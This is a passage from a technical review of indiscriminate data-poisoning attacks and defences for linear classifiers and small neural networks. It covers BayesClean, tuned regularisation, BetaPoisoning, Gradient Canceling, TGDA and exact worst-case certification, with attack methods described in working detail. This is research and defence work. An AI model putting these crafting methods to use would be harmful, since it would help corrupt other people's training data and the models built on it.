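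TRIM and SEVER require the defender to choose in advance how many points to delete, and the researchers set this to 40% throughout. When only a few points are poisoned, such a defence deletes mostly genuine data, which can hurt the model even if the attack is weak. Some of the negative results may therefore come from the loss of genuine data and not from poisoning points evading the filter. But a real defender faces the same difficulty, since nobody knows the poisoning fraction beforehand.

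### A defence that widens with the data

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose BayesClean, a defence that doesn't need trusted data or a guess at the poisoning fraction. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which predicts a value and a standard deviation for each point, and uses both to decide which training points to keep. Poisoning points that don't match the genuine pattern increase the model's estimate of the noise, so the standard deviations grow and the defence deletes fewer genuine points.

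The researchers describe the accepted region as a band extending 0.5 standard deviations on either side of the prediction. The printed rule differs slightly because it compares the absolute value of the label with the absolute value of the prediction plus half a standard deviation. It therefore does not delete a point whose label is positive but far below a positive prediction.

BayesClean was competitive at low poisoning fractions and did better than most other defences above 20–30%, even against stealthy attacks. In an artificial example, TRIM started to fail at a poisoning fraction of about 24%, even though it was given the exact number of poisoning points. BayesClean still worked at 30%. DUTI, a defence that relies on a small trusted dataset, also did well on every dataset except house prices. For neural networks, BayesClean was again most useful against stealthy attacks with many poisoning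 points, but defences still often made the networks worse.

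## Choosing the regularisation strength under attack

A victim can try to filter out the poisoning points before training, or keep all the data and penalise large weights, which limits how far a few examples can move the model. Many learners already include such a penalty, so using it as a defence would take almost no extra effort. How well it works depends on its strength and on which data the victim uses to choose that strength.

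### What a penalty does to a poisoning point

The two common penalties are L2, used in ridge regression, and L1, used in LASSO. L2 adds ½ρ‖w‖² to the training objective, where ρ is the penalty's strength and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. L1 adds ρ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. L2 pulls a weight towards zero in proportion to its size, while L1 pulls with constant force ρ, so it can hold a weight at exactly zero. Suppose the data alone would set one weight to 2 and another to 0.4, and the unpenalised objective has a curvature of 10 along each. An L2 penalty of strength 5 shrinks them to 1.33 and 0.27, while an L1 penalty of the same strength gives 1.5 and 0.

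L2 limits an attacker by adding ρ to the curvature in every direction, which shrinks H⁻¹ in the implicit gradient, −M H⁻¹ g. With ρ = 1, a direction with curvature 0.01 contributes a factor of about 1 to H⁻¹ instead of 100, so a few odd examples can no longer push the model far along it. The factor hardly changes for a direction with curvature 100, which the genuine data determine well. L1 adds no curvature, but it protects the weights it holds at zero, since the training data cannot move such a weight until the gradient of their total loss with respect to it exceeds ρ in magnitude.

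The best regularisation strength depends on the attack, as the earlier example of estimating an average shows. One poisoning point of 7 among ten numbers moved the estimate from 5 to 5.2. With an L2 penalty the estimate is 52/(10 + ρ), and ρ = 0.4 brings it back to 5. If two of the ten numbers are poisoning 7s, it takes ρ = 0.8, and with no attack the best value is 0. If the one poisoning point is a 3 instead, the estimate falls to 4.8 and any penalty makes it worse, because a penalty can only undo poisoning that makes the weights too large.

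### The objection to a fixed penalty

Xiao and colleagues attacked LASSO, ridge regression and the elastic net. They chose the regularisation strength by cross-validation on clean data (training on most of the data, testing on the rest, and repeating with a different part held out each time), then kept it fixed however many poisoning points they added.

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*, argued that keeping the regularisation penalty fixed overstates the damage. A victim can tune the penalty again when the data changes, and may end up with a stronger one. They assumed that the victim has a small validation set of trusted examples to tune on.

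In one example, a logistic regression classifier was trained on two clouds of 16 points each, plus one poisoning point that could be placed anywhere in a large square. The poisoning point shifted the decision boundary a long way when there was no penalty, and only slightly with an L2 penalty of strength 20. When the best penalty was found for each of many positions of the poisoning point, it was much stronger at the positions where the point could do the most harm.

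### Tuning and attacking in the same training run

Their formulation puts the attacker and the learner into one bilevel problem:

choose ρ to minimise, and the poisoning points to maximise, L(D_val, ŵ),

where ŵ is the w that minimises the training objective on the clean and poisoned data together, with penalty ρ. Both sides use the same trusted validation set, which is a worst-case assumption about what the attacker knows.

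In the printed formula, the learner sets ρ before the attacker responds. A learner who tunes ρ on data that have already arrived moves second, which can only help the learner. In practice, the algorithm updates both players' choices at once and looks for a saddle point, where neither player gains from a small change to its own choice.

One backward pass gives both gradients, since they share the vector u and the Hessian products that update it. The penalty's gradient only needs an additional running total, which starts at zero. For L2, the training gradient contains the term ρw, whose derivative with respect to ρ is w, so each backward step subtracts η(w_t · u) from the total. For L1, the signs of the weights replace w_t.

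In the two-step example used to explain the back-gradient, u was −1.15 when the backward pass reached w_1 = −0.1 and −0.575 when it reached w_0 = 0. With a step size of 0.1, these steps contribute −0.1 × (−0.1) × (−1.15) = −0.0115 and 0 to the derivative of the validation loss with respect to ρ. Raising ρ from 0 to 0.1 should therefore lower the validation loss by about 0.00115, and retraining gives the same figure. A single backward pass thus shows that the attacker should increase x_c and the learner should increase ρ.

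Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues developed the method further in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023). They adjust the logarithm of the regularisation strength ρ, which keeps ρ positive. In each of 120 to 180 rounds, they move the poisoning points up their gradient and the regularisation strength down its gradient.

### Digits, clothes and photographs

The 2021 experiments used logistic regression on three two-class problems with 512 training examples, and poisoning points replaced up to 16.6% of them. The 2023 experiments were about ten times larger and added neural networks with two hidden layers:

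| Task | Training images | Trusted validation images | Test images | Network parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0 against 8 | 5,000 | 500 | 3,000 | 25,393 |
| Fashion-MNIST, trousers against pullovers | 5,000 | 500 | 3,000 | 25,393 |
| CIFAR-10, aeroplanes against frogs | 5,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 198,785 |

The attacker copied training images, flipped the copies' labels, and replaced genuine images with them, up to a poisoning fraction of 35%. The attack optimised 350 images at once (over a million pixel values for the photographs), then froze them and started on the next 350. Every result is an average over ten random splits.

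For logistic regression, the test error followed the same pattern on all three tasks:

| Penalty | Error without poisoning | Error as the poisoning fraction grows |
|---|---|---|
| None | Low | Rises steeply |
| Fixed, tuned on clean data | Low | Rises steeply |
| Fixed, very strong | Higher, most of all on CIFAR-10 | Rises moderately |
| Learned with the trusted set | About as low as with no penalty | Rises moderately, and ends close to the very strong penalty |

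The second row sets the penalty as Xiao and colleagues did, which did little to protect the model. Their result therefore holds for a victim who never retunes. The last row supports the objection for a victim who retunes with trusted data, but none of these studies repeated the test on PDF malware, where Xiao and colleagues had found the damage.

The learned penalty grew with the poisoning fraction and then levelled off. Without a penalty, poisoning made the weights larger. A penalty can undo this kind of damage, but seemingly only up to a point. Beyond that, a stronger penalty probably harms the fit to the genuine data more than it reduces the effect of the poisoning.

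In the 2023 tests, the victim was trained for as many steps as the attacker had assumed, with the same step size. The 2021 tests are more realistic because the victim trained on small random batches with a smaller step size than the attacker had used. The pattern was the same.

A low error with the learned penalty does not prove that no attack could do more damage. The algorithm uses gradients to search on behalf of both the attacker and the learner, and either search can stop at a poor solution. For the networks, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues noticed a small gap between the learned and the very strong penalty at high poisoning fractions, and attributed it to the learner stopping at a poor value. If the attacker's search also sometimes stops too early, the learned penalty will look safer than it is.

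### L1, L2 and the choice of features

In theory, L2 regularisation should protect better than L1 because it makes a learning algorithm more stable, meaning that replacing one training example changes its output less. L1 does not necessarily improve stability, because a small change in the data can switch a weight between zero and a nonzero value. In the 2023 experiments, however, L1 and L2 reduced the test error by similar amounts once the learner could tune the regularisation strength on trusted data.

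They differed more in which features the model relied on. Xiao and colleagues had found that a very small number of poisoning points made feature selection about as good as picking at random. They measured this with Kuncheva's consistency index, which compares the k features selected before an attack with the k selected after it. If the two sets share r of the d available features, the index is

(rd − k²) / (k(d − k)).

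The index equals 1 for identical sets and is about 0 for random ones. Two random sets of 40 pixels out of 784 share about two pixels on average. If two sets of that size share 20, the index is 0.47.

For logistic regression in 2023, the index fell as the poisoning fraction rose, whatever the penalty. It fell most with no penalty and least with a very strong one, especially L2. With the learned penalty, the drop was generally in between. The learner tunes ρ to lower the validation loss, which doesn't reward keeping the same features. A hospital that wants to know which symptoms its model relies on would therefore get less protection from the learned penalty than the test error suggests.

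### One penalty for each layer

A network can have a separate regularisation penalty for each layer, and each penalty adds only one running total to the backward pass. The networks in the 2023 study were vulnerable without regularisation, which helped them more than it helped logistic regression. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues explain that an attacker has more freedom to bend a network's decision boundary, so limiting that freedom matters more.

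They also drew new random starting weights every time they updated the poisoning points, so that the points would not depend on a single initialisation.

Using a separate penalty for each layer barely changed the test error compared with a single penalty, but how the penalties grew may indicate where the attack acts. The penalties on the second hidden layer and the output layer grew faster than the one on the first layer, although on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 the first layer's penalty grew at a similar rate from a poisoning fraction of about 20%. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues conclude that the later layers are more vulnerable. This evidence is indirect, because a learned penalty also depends on how many weights a layer has and how large they normally are. In the smaller network, the first layer holds about 99% of the parameters.

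In principle the learner could give every weight its own penalty, as Maclaurin and colleagues did for ordinary training. But with hundreds or thousands of penalties and only 500 trusted images, the learner might overfit the validation set.

### How much trusted data, and what if there is none?

More trusted validation data did not always help the victim, because the attacker could use them too. Without a penalty, a larger validation set made the attack stronger on MNIST and CIFAR-10, because the poisoning points overfitted less to the validation images. With a learned penalty, a smaller validation set gave a lower test error on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but a higher one on CIFAR-10. An attacker who cannot see the trusted set would presumably do less damage, but the experiments did not test this.

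Without trusted data, the argument for retuning mostly fails. A victim who cross-validates on poisoned data tests each candidate penalty on examples that include poisoning points, and so favours a penalty that fits them. In the example with the average, suppose the held-out numbers also contain one 7 for every nine clean numbers. Their average is 5.2, which the poisoned estimate matches exactly, so the victim chooses no penalty. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues make the general argument but did not test such a victim, as they cross-validated their penalty on clean data. *Indiscriminate data poisoning against supervised learning*, Carnerero Cano's doctoral thesis (2024), also credits regularisation with a benefit on the condition that the learner tunes it on a trusted dataset.

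As with the outlier filter built from trusted data, the victim could instead train on the 500 trusted images alone. At a poisoning fraction of 35%, this might do better than the learned penalty, but the experiments don't include that comparison.

### The price of a strong penalty

A victim with no trusted data could fix a strong penalty and accept a higher error on clean data. Later work on other attacks found a similar trade-off. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020) describes attacks that shrink the distance an input from one chosen class can move with a guarantee that the model's answer won't change. Strong weight penalties made models trained without noise hard to poison, but lowered their clean accuracy on the chosen class from 99% to 92%. For models trained on noisy copies of the images, the penalty cut the average guaranteed distance from 1.48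 to 0.85 before any attack. In *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026), a penalty on gradients instead of weights made backdoors on CIFAR images less successful, but increasing it always reduced test performance.

A strong penalty does not guarantee protection. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang built attacks for a victim with an L2 penalty of 0.09, then varied the victim's actual penalty from 0.009 to 0.9. When the victim also filtered out points far from the class centres, the error generally rose as the penalty got stronger. At the weakest penalty, the gradient attack caused an error below 10%, while the min-max attack still reached 22%. Koh et al. concluded that their attacks do not exploit overfitting, because a stronger penalty would then have weakened them.

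Carnerero-Cano and colleagues reply that the two studies assume different threat models, so the results cannot be compared directly. That is fair, since the victim in the 2018 study does not tune the penalty on trusted data, but there may also be a more basic reason. A linear classifier's answer depends only on the sign of a weighted sum, so shrinking all its weights and its constant by the same factor changes no answer. A penalty therefore helps only if it also improves the direction of the weights. Under a very strong penalty, the weights of a linear support vector machine approach a plain sum of the training examples, each multiplied by its label of 1 or −1. Points far from the origin then count for more than others, and attackers tend to add such points. The digit tests by Demontis and colleagues are consistent with this, since an attacker with full knowledge did almost as much damage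 to strongly penalised logistic regression as to the weakly penalised version.

### Attackers who want particular errors

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also wrote down a general version of the problem, in which the attacker maximises any objective on any chosen inputs while the learner still minimises the validation loss. They did not test it and left targeted attacks to future work. All their tasks have two classes, so the experiments don't test error-specific attacks like the one that made the classifier label 8s as 3s.

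The general version takes more computation because the attacker and the learner no longer differentiate the same loss. Each needs its own starting value for u, and so its own backward pass. Tuning the penalty would probably also be a weaker defence. In the ten-digit attack, the error on 8s rose by about 30 percentage points, but about one digit in ten is an 8, so the overall error rose by only about three. A learner who tunes the penalty to lower the average loss would have little reason to choose a much stronger one, since it would raise the error on the other nine digits. A learner who knew which digit was at risk could give it more weight in the validation loss.

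A backdoor is even harder to counter by tuning the regularisation strength, because a trusted validation set contains no images with the attacker's mark. The backdoor therefore barely changes the validation loss, and the learner keeps the regularisation strength that suits clean data.

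## Attacking linear classifiers without back-gradients

The back-gradient attack retrains the victim's model every time it moves a poisoning point, then works backwards through the training steps. This may be unnecessary for a linear classifier. Training one with a weight penalty has a single best solution, so attackers have simpler ways to choose their points, and researchers might be able to calculate the most damage any attack could do.

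### Poisoning the densest part of a class

*The Hammer and the Nut* (Cinà, Biggio and colleagues, 2021) drops the bilevel problem altogether. Its attack, BetaPoisoning, picks a class, finds where genuine examples of that class are densest, and adds a point there with another label. Against a classifier of 4s and 0s, for example, it might create a very typical 4 and label it 0.

The attack measures crowding with a kernel density estimate. For a poisoning point x_c and n genuine examples x_1 to x_n of the chosen class, the estimate is

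P(x_c) = (1/n) Σ_i exp(−‖x_c − x_i‖² / h),

where h is the average distance between pairs of these examples. A genuine example close to x_c adds almost 1 to the sum, and a distant one adds almost nothing. Suppose there is one feature and the class has examples at 0, 1 and 2. Then h is 4/3, and the density is 0.65 at 1, 0.51 at 0 and 0.02 at 4, so the attack would put its point near 1.

The attacker doesn't adjust every pixel. They draw a few genuine examples at random, called prototypes, and build the poisoning point as a weighted mix of them:

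x_c = β_1 x_1 + … + β_k x_k.

The weights β start as random numbers between 0 and 1. Gradient ascent on the density adjusts them until the density changes by less than 0.00001 in a step, and the attacker clips any pixel that leaves the valid range. Fifteen prototypes were enough for MNIST and 30 for CIFAR-10, so the attacker optimises 15 weights instead of 784 pixel values, or 30 instead of 3,072. The density doesn't depend on any model, so the attacker never trains a classifier and needs only data similar to the victim's.

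Cinà and colleagues call the idea counter-intuitive. In a two-dimensional example, the validation loss was highest when the poisoning point sat in a corner far from the densest region. The heuristic probably works anyway because a linear classifier has a flat boundary. It cannot fit a typical 4 labelled 0 without moving that boundary towards many genuine 4s.

They tested the attack on linear support vector machines and logistic regression, each with a strong and a weak penalty. The tasks were two pairs of MNIST digits (4 against 0, 9 against 8) with 400 training images, and two pairs of CIFAR-10 classes (frogs against ships, horses against ships) with 300. The attacker added points up to a poisoning fraction of 20%. The heuristic lowered accuracy about as much as attacks that follow the implicit gradient, and sometimes more when the penalty was weak. It was also much faster:

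| Task | Learner | Implicit-gradient attack | Density heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST pairs, 100 points | Support vector machine | 123–168 s | 11 s |
| MNIST pairs, 100 points | Logistic regression | 261–460 s | 11 s |
| CIFAR-10 pairs, 75 points | Support vector machine | 40–116 s | 6–7 s |
| CIFAR-10 pairs, 75 points | Logistic regression | 6,386–17,789 s | 7–9 s |

The paper cites the back-gradient attack but does not compare against it. The back-gradient attack does not need to solve a linear system, so it might have narrowed the runtime gap on CIFAR-10, where the slowest attack took almost five hours. It would still have had to retrain the classifier at every step, which the heuristic never does.

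Gürsoy, Kara and Köprücü (2022), in *Beta poisoning attacks against machine learning models*, found the heuristic ineffective against neural networks, even after trying four density estimates and three distance measures. Against linear models, the choice of density estimate made a large difference.

Beta Poisoning's points are also easy to find, because they cluster tightly around the average of the class they imitate. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, flagged any example that lay close to one class's average but carried the other class's label. At a poisoning fraction of 20%, on one pair of MNIST digits and one pair of CIFAR-10 classes, this flagged every poisoning point and no genuine images. They chose the distance threshold that gave the best result, which a defender could not do without knowing which points were poisoned.

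### Four attacks with similar results

If a method that ignores the model can match a gradient attack, both may be close to the worst case, or both may be far from it. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared four strong attacks on undefended two-class linear models. One was a gradient attack based on influence functions, and another was min-max. The other two start from a harmful model and look for points that would make training produce it.

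The four attacks usually did about equally well on the same dataset, but the damage varied widely between datasets. With poisoned points equal to 3% of the clean data, the best attack raised a support vector machine's error by 2.4 percentage points on the digits 1 and 7, by 6.6 on 4 and 9, and by 31.9 on the Enron emails.

Suya and colleagues explain the differences by two properties of the data, both measured along the clean model's weight vector. Classes that are far apart relative to their spread are harder to poison, and so are datasets whose permitted feature values cover a short range. An upper limit on the damage shows why. Suppose the victim minimises the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), which is at least 1 for every misclassified example. The poisoned model has the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned data, so its total cannot exceed the total for the clean model. The error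 after poisoning is therefore at most

(clean model's loss on clean data) + ε × (largest loss of any permitted point under the clean model),

where ε is the number of poisoning points divided by the number of clean ones. If the clean loss is 0.05, ε is 0.03 and no permitted point has a loss above 4, no attack can push the error above 17%.

This limit can be far above what any attack achieves. Suya and colleagues worked out the best attack exactly only for a single feature, with each class normally distributed and the weight restricted to 1 or −1. In that case, the best attack puts every point at one end or the other of the permitted range, with the label that fits worst. The density heuristic does almost the opposite, putting its points in the middle of a class.

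For real data, agreement between four attacks is only indirect evidence that they are near the worst case. The digit tests by Demontis and colleagues give more direct evidence that gradient attacks can fall short of it, since some transferred attacks beat the attack with full knowledge.

### One problem instead of two

Costa and colleagues rewrote the poisoning of two-class logistic regression so that a global solver could show how far local attacks fall short of the optimum. The attacker's objective is the loss on the clean training data.

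They begin by removing the inner problem. Since the penalty λ‖w‖² leaves training with a single minimum, the attacker can treat the weights w as extra unknowns and require the training gradient to be zero. For an example x, let the signed score θ be w · x if its label is 0 and −w · x if its label is 1. The example's loss is then φ(θ) = log(1 + e^θ), and the requirement is

Σ_i s_i α_i x_i + 2λw = 0,

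where s_i is 1 for label 0 and −1 for label 1, the sum covers clean and poisoned examples, and α_i = 1/(1 + e^(−θ_i)) is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label.

The S-shaped formula for α makes this hard to solve globally. Costa and colleagues let each α be any number between 0 and 1, and then use a standard inequality from convex analysis to force it to the right value:

φ(θ) + α log α + (1 − α) log(1 − α) − αθ ≥ 0.

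The left side, called the gap, is zero only when α has the correct value for θ. At θ = 0, for example, the correct value is 0.5, and α = 0.8 gives a gap of 0.19. Because no gap can be negative, requiring their sum to be at most zero makes every gap zero. Taking the dot product of the zero-gradient equation with w shows that the terms αθ add up to −2λ‖w‖². Substituting this into the requirement gives a single convex inequality, which solvers handle well.

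The unknown features x_c of each poisoning point are still multiplied by the unknown α. Replacing this product with a new variable h = αx_c makes the zero-gradient equation linear. This leaves one nonlinear equation per poisoning point, αθ = ±w · h, in which unknowns are multiplied together.

Costa and colleagues prove that the new problem and the original have the same solutions and the same optimal value. They also bound the size of every unknown in the awkward equations. A global solver needs these bounds because it splits the possible values into boxes, calculates an upper limit on the damage within each box, and discards boxes that cannot beat the best attack found so far.

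The eight datasets had between 214 and 4,601 examples and at most 58 features, including the constant. Costa and colleagues trained on 30% of each dataset and added poisoning points equal to 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the clean training data. A local solver started from five random positions found damaging attacks, usually in under a second. With 20% added, accuracy at detecting forged banknotes fell by 29 percentage points. On Spambase, accuracy fell by 26 percentage points with 5% added and barely fell further with more, although the clean training loss kept rising.

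They then gave a global solver an hour for each of 128 runs, but it never proved that an attack was the best possible. At the smallest poisoning budget on a breast cancer dataset, the best attack found had a loss of 45.6. Using the zero-gradient equation directly, the solver could not lower the upper limit on the loss below the 149 given by a simple formula. The new form lowered the limit to 73.8, so the worst case could still be 62% above the best known attack. Across all the datasets and budgets, this gap ranged from 4% to 78% with the new form.

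The local attacks may be better than these gaps suggest. On Spambase, the local solver's average loss over five splits of the data was about 908 with the smallest budget and 998 with the largest. On one of those splits, the global solver's best attacks reached losses of 913 and 999. However, Costa and colleagues did not run an implicit-gradient or back-gradient attack, so their results do not show how close either comes to the limit.

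### Certifying the worst case

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, proved some attacks optimal on smaller problems. A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Their program represents the attacker's changes, every step of gradient descent and the final test in one set of equations. One yes-or-no variable per training example records whether the attacker changed it, and the sum of these variables cannot exceed the attacker's budget. Other yes-or-no variables record whether an example's hinge loss is above zero at each step and which class the final model gives to each test example.

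Like the back-gradient, this method follows the actual training steps and doesn't assume that training has converged. But the program covers every choice of poisoning points at once, while the back-gradient gives the slope at only one. If the solver finishes, it returns an attack that is provably the most harmful. If it runs out of time, its upper limit on the harm is still valid.

All the tests used linear models and a limit of one hour:

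- **Iris:** 80 flowers with four measurements each. The attacker could replace eight of them with any points in a bounded region, and training took 16 steps.
- **Diabetes:** 320 patients and a regression model. The attacker could shift 50 labels by up to 0.5, and the optimal attack made the training loss oscillate instead of settling.
- **Halfmoons:** 100 artificial points in two classes, with label flipping only. The solver proved optimality for up to five flips.

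The problem grows quickly, with about 75 million ways to flip five labels out of 100. On the Iris data, tighter limits on the unknowns helped the solver prove its guarantee sooner but barely changed the attacks it found. A simple local search, which swapped a few poisoned examples for clean ones and retrained, found strong attacks much faster. In these small problems, finding a good attack was easier than proving that no better one existed.

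The guarantee is also limited to one set of starting weights and one order of the training data, so a victim who shuffles the data differently needs a new certificate. Sosnin and colleagues did not measure how close gradient attacks come to their exact optimum, although problems of this size would allow it.

### More than two classes

Most of this evidence concerns two classes. Costa and colleagues leave multiclass logistic regression to future work, and Sosnin and colleagues write their classification constraints for two labels but note that they can be extended. Cinà and colleagues tested the density heuristic on two sets of three digits (3, 5 and 7; 0, 4 and 9) against support vector machines trained on 400 images, and found that it did more damage than random label flips. They included no optimised attack because the one they had used against support vector machines handles only two classes.

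There is stronger evidence for ten classes that attacks based on gradients through training can fall far short. In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) attacked multiclass logistic regression on 42,000 MNIST digits with a method called Gradient Canceling. They first altered the weights of a trained model directly until its accuracy fell from 92% to 21%. They then computed the gradient of the clean data's loss at these bad weights and adjusted the poisoning images until their gradients cancelled it. If the total gradient is zero, the bad weights are a minimum for the mixed data, and ordinary training will lead there. The attacker trains no model while crafting the images.

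They compared it with TGDA, their earlier attack, which follows a gradient that accounts for the victim's retraining. The table shows the fall in accuracy in percentage points. The last column shows the fall when the poisoning images are clipped to the range of genuine pixel values.

| Points added, relative to clean data | TGDA | Gradient Canceling | Gradient Canceling, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
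| 3% | 2.8 | 23 | 11 |
| 10% | 4.0 | 64 | 27 |
| 100% | 9.0 | 67 | 29 |

The clipped column is the fairer comparison because an ordinary image file cannot hold a pixel darker than black. In that column, Gradient Canceling did about four times as much damage as TGDA with the fewest poisoning points. This shows that a ten-class linear model can be much more vulnerable than a gradient attack suggests, although the comparison does not include the back-gradient attack itself.

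Lu and colleagues also calculated how many poisoning points an attacker needs to reach a chosen model. In two-class logistic regression, the clean data may push the weights back from the target towards zero, while each poisoning point can push them outwards with a force of at most about 0.28. If the clean data's average push is 0.14, the attacker needs at least half as many poisoning points as clean ones. Any number above this threshold is enough if the poisoning points may take any value.

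With ten classes, the forces have to balance separately for every pair of outputs, but the threshold involves only a single sum, so meeting it no longer guarantees success. The threshold is also for reaching one particular model, which an attacker may not need to do. For the MNIST target, the two-class formula gave a threshold of more poisoning points than clean ones, but unclipped poisoning points numbering a tenth of the clean data caused 64 of the 71 percentage points of damage.

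## Neural networks on the full digit data

Muñoz-González and colleagues intended the back-gradient attack for neural networks, but they tested it on only one deep network, with ten poisoning points, and it had little effect.

### The convolutional network of 2017

Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked the convolutional network, which has more than 450,000 parameters, in the same setting as logistic regression on the digits 1, 5 and 6. They added 10 points to 1,000 images, a poisoning fraction of just under 1%. They optimised the points one at a time, in two passes over the whole set. For each move they searched for a good step size, which reduced how often they had to retrain the network. They repeated the experiment on five random splits.

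The paper reports that the network's error rose slightly but not significantly, and gives no figure for the increase. Ten poisoning points had more than doubled the error of logistic regression, from 2% to 4.3%.

The poisoning points did not transfer between models either. Those crafted against logistic regression had no effect on the network. Those crafted against the network harmed logistic regression about as much as random label flips did, because the attack had barely changed their pixels.

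The paper still concludes that neural networks "can be significantly compromised" by an attacker who controls a small fraction of the training data. The evidence is the small network in the spam and ransomware tests. It had only about 570 parameters on the spam data, and its error reached 25% only when poisoning points made up about 15% of the data. The paper also gives the lack of an extensive test on deep networks as its main limitation, and says that deep networks may resist poisoning better than other learners. The claim therefore holds for very small networks with very little data. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) calls the 2017 attacks on neural networks ineffective because accuracy fell by less than 1%, which fits the convolutional network but not the small one.

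### The repeat on all of MNIST

In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) ran the back-gradient attack on all of MNIST. They split its 60,000 training images into 42,000 for training and 18,000 for validation, and measured accuracy on the usual 10,000 test images. The attacker added 1,260 poisoning images, equal to 3% of the clean training data. They attacked logistic regression, a three-layer fully connected network, and a convolutional network with two convolutional layers.

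The table shows the test accuracy after each attack, with the time the attack took in brackets. TGDA is their own attack.

| Attack | Logistic regression | Three-layer network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.35% | 98.04% | 99.13% |
| Label flipping | 90.83% | 97.99% | 99.12% |
| Min-max | 89.80% (0.7 h) | 98.07% (13 h) | 99.55% (63 h) |
| Improved min-max | 89.56% (19 h) | 97.82% (73 h) | 99.05% (246 h) |
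| Back-gradient | 89.82% (27 h) | 97.67% (239 h) | 99.02% (2,153 h) |
| TGDA | 89.56% (1.1 h) | 96.54% (15 h) | 98.02% (75 h) |

The back-gradient attack on the convolutional network ran for almost 90 days and caused 11 extra errors on 10,000 test images, too few to distinguish from chance. The min-max attack, which is also meant to increase errors, left the same network with 42 fewer errors than before. On the three-layer network, the back-gradient attack caused 37 extra errors.

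The poisoning had a larger effect on logistic regression, raising the error by about a third, from 7.65% to 10.18%. In the 2017 experiment on 1,000 digits, the error almost doubled, although the poisoning fraction there was 5.7%.

Some of the weakness may come from the way Lu and colleagues ran the attack. They say they used existing code for the older methods, but the code that Imperial College London released covers only small classifiers of 1s and 7s, so they must have extended it. They don't say how many training steps they unrolled, which can change the gradient a lot. Their label-flipping rule also replaces each digit's label with 10 minus the digit, which leaves every 5 correctly labelled and gives every 0 the nonexistent label 10.

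### Why the size of the training set matters

In a separate test on the digits 1 and 7, Lu and colleagues varied the size of the training set and kept the number of poisoning points at 3% of it. Both the back-gradient attack and the 2012 attack on support vector machines became weaker as the training set grew.

In the earlier example of estimating an average, one 7 among ten numbers moves the estimate from 5 to 5.2, and a hundred 7s among a thousand numbers move it by the same amount. With a single parameter, only the fraction of poisoned points matters. But a digit classifier has thousands of parameters, and 1,000 images determine many of them poorly. More genuine images constrain the model in more directions, which may be why the same fraction of poison does less damage in a larger training set. Lu and colleagues don't explain the effect, but this explanation would also cover the similar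 result in the pGAN tests.

Two attacks tested at the same poisoning fraction are not comparable if one victim model was trained on 100 examples and the other on 42,000. Testing on a small training set also hides how long an attack takes on a large one. The back-gradient attack took about 1.7 hours per poisoning point against the convolutional network, which was trained on 42,000 images.

### Moving one point at a time

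Lu and colleagues attribute the long running time to crafting poisoning points one after another. The time grows with the number of points, and an attacker who adjusts one point while holding the rest fixed cannot easily coordinate the points.

They also object that earlier attacks update the victim's model only once between the attacker's moves, although a real victim trains until convergence. The objection does not fit the 2017 paper, whose pseudocode trains the model for T steps before every move.

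The criticism of the running time is fair, but it applies to the order of work, not to the back-gradient. The backward pass computes the same sequence of vectors u whichever point the attacker wants to move, and each point then needs only its own product M u, which takes little compute. One training run and one backward pass could therefore provide the gradients for all 1,260 points. Wongrassamee's joint updates worked on a small sample of MNIST, but none of these comparisons included them on the full data.

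### Total gradient descent ascent

Lu and colleagues treat poisoning as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower then responds as well as possible. The attacker leads by choosing the data, and the victim follows by training on them. Their attack, total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), alternates between a step by the attacker to increase the validation loss and ordinary training steps by the victim to reduce its own loss.

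The attacker's "total gradient" accounts for how the victim's parameters respond to the poisoning points. It is −M H⁻¹ g, the implicit gradient from the two-class attacks, which the 2017 method was designed to avoid. Lu and colleagues compute it with the conjugate gradient method. They describe the back-gradient as the same kind of attack with a limited number of unrolled steps, and TGDA as the limit when that number goes to infinity. This agrees with the earlier calculation that many backward steps from a minimum add up to H⁻¹. A network still in training is not at a minimum, so for networks the formula is only an approximation.

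The other change is that the attacker doesn't adjust pixels. A second neural network, the generator, takes a genuine image and its label and returns an altered image. If θ stands for the generator's parameters and x_j for its j-th output, the chain rule gives the attacker's gradient as

Σ_j (∂x_j/∂θ) × (poisoning gradient for x_j),

so each change to θ moves all the poisoning points at once. The attack goes like this:

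1. Train the generator to reproduce genuine images, and train the victim's model on clean data.
2. Change θ by one step in the direction that raises the validation loss.
3. Train the victim's model for 20 steps on the clean and generated images.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 200 passes through the data.
5. Generate the 1,260 images, give them their original labels, and train a new model from scratch on the clean and poisoned data.

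The labels stay correct, unlike those in the 2017 attack. The images aimed at the two networks look much like the originals, but those aimed at logistic regression are visibly altered.

TGDA more than doubled the convolutional network's error, from 0.87% to 1.98%, in 75 hours instead of 2,153. Three runs gave almost the same result. The attack is still modest, because accuracy fell by only 1.1 percentage points with poisoning points equal to 3% of the data. Lu and colleagues want an attack whose damage is far larger than its share of the data, which is possible in some simpler problems.

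Several variations of the attack show which parts of the method matter. Without step 1 for the generator, the convolutional network lost 0.41 points of accuracy instead of 1.11. When the victim's model never retrained during the attack, the three-layer network lost only 0.02 points. Maximising the loss on the training data, including the poisoning points, had no useful effect on any of the three models. Taking 20 attacker steps for every victim step increased the three-layer network's loss of accuracy from 1.50 to 1.71 points, but took ten times the computation of the standard setting.

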